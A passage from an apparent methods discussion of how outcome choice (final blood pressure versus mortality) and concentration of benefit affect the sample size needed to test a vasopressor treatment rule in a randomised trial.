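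The choice of outcome affects the number of patients needed even more. Suppose a new vasopressor rule raised average final blood pressure by 2.4 mmHg, about the gain estimated in the single-decision analysis, and the standard deviation of final blood pressure was 10 mmHg. A trial that randomised patients individually would need only about 540 to detect the change with 80% probability. If the same rule reduced mortality from 30% to 29%, a trial would need about 65,000 to detect it. Researchers would be tempted to measure only blood pressure, but that would miss the drug's harms.

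A benefit is much easier to detect when the policy changes recommendations in only a few situations. If the recommendation changed for only one patient in ten and the whole benefit fell on those patients, the same overall reduction of 1 point would be a fall from 30% to 20% among them. Detecting that would take about 580 such patients, whom the hospitals could find by screening about 5,800. But changing a coefficient shifts the probability of treatment slightly for nearly everyone, so there may be no small group where the benefit is concentrated.
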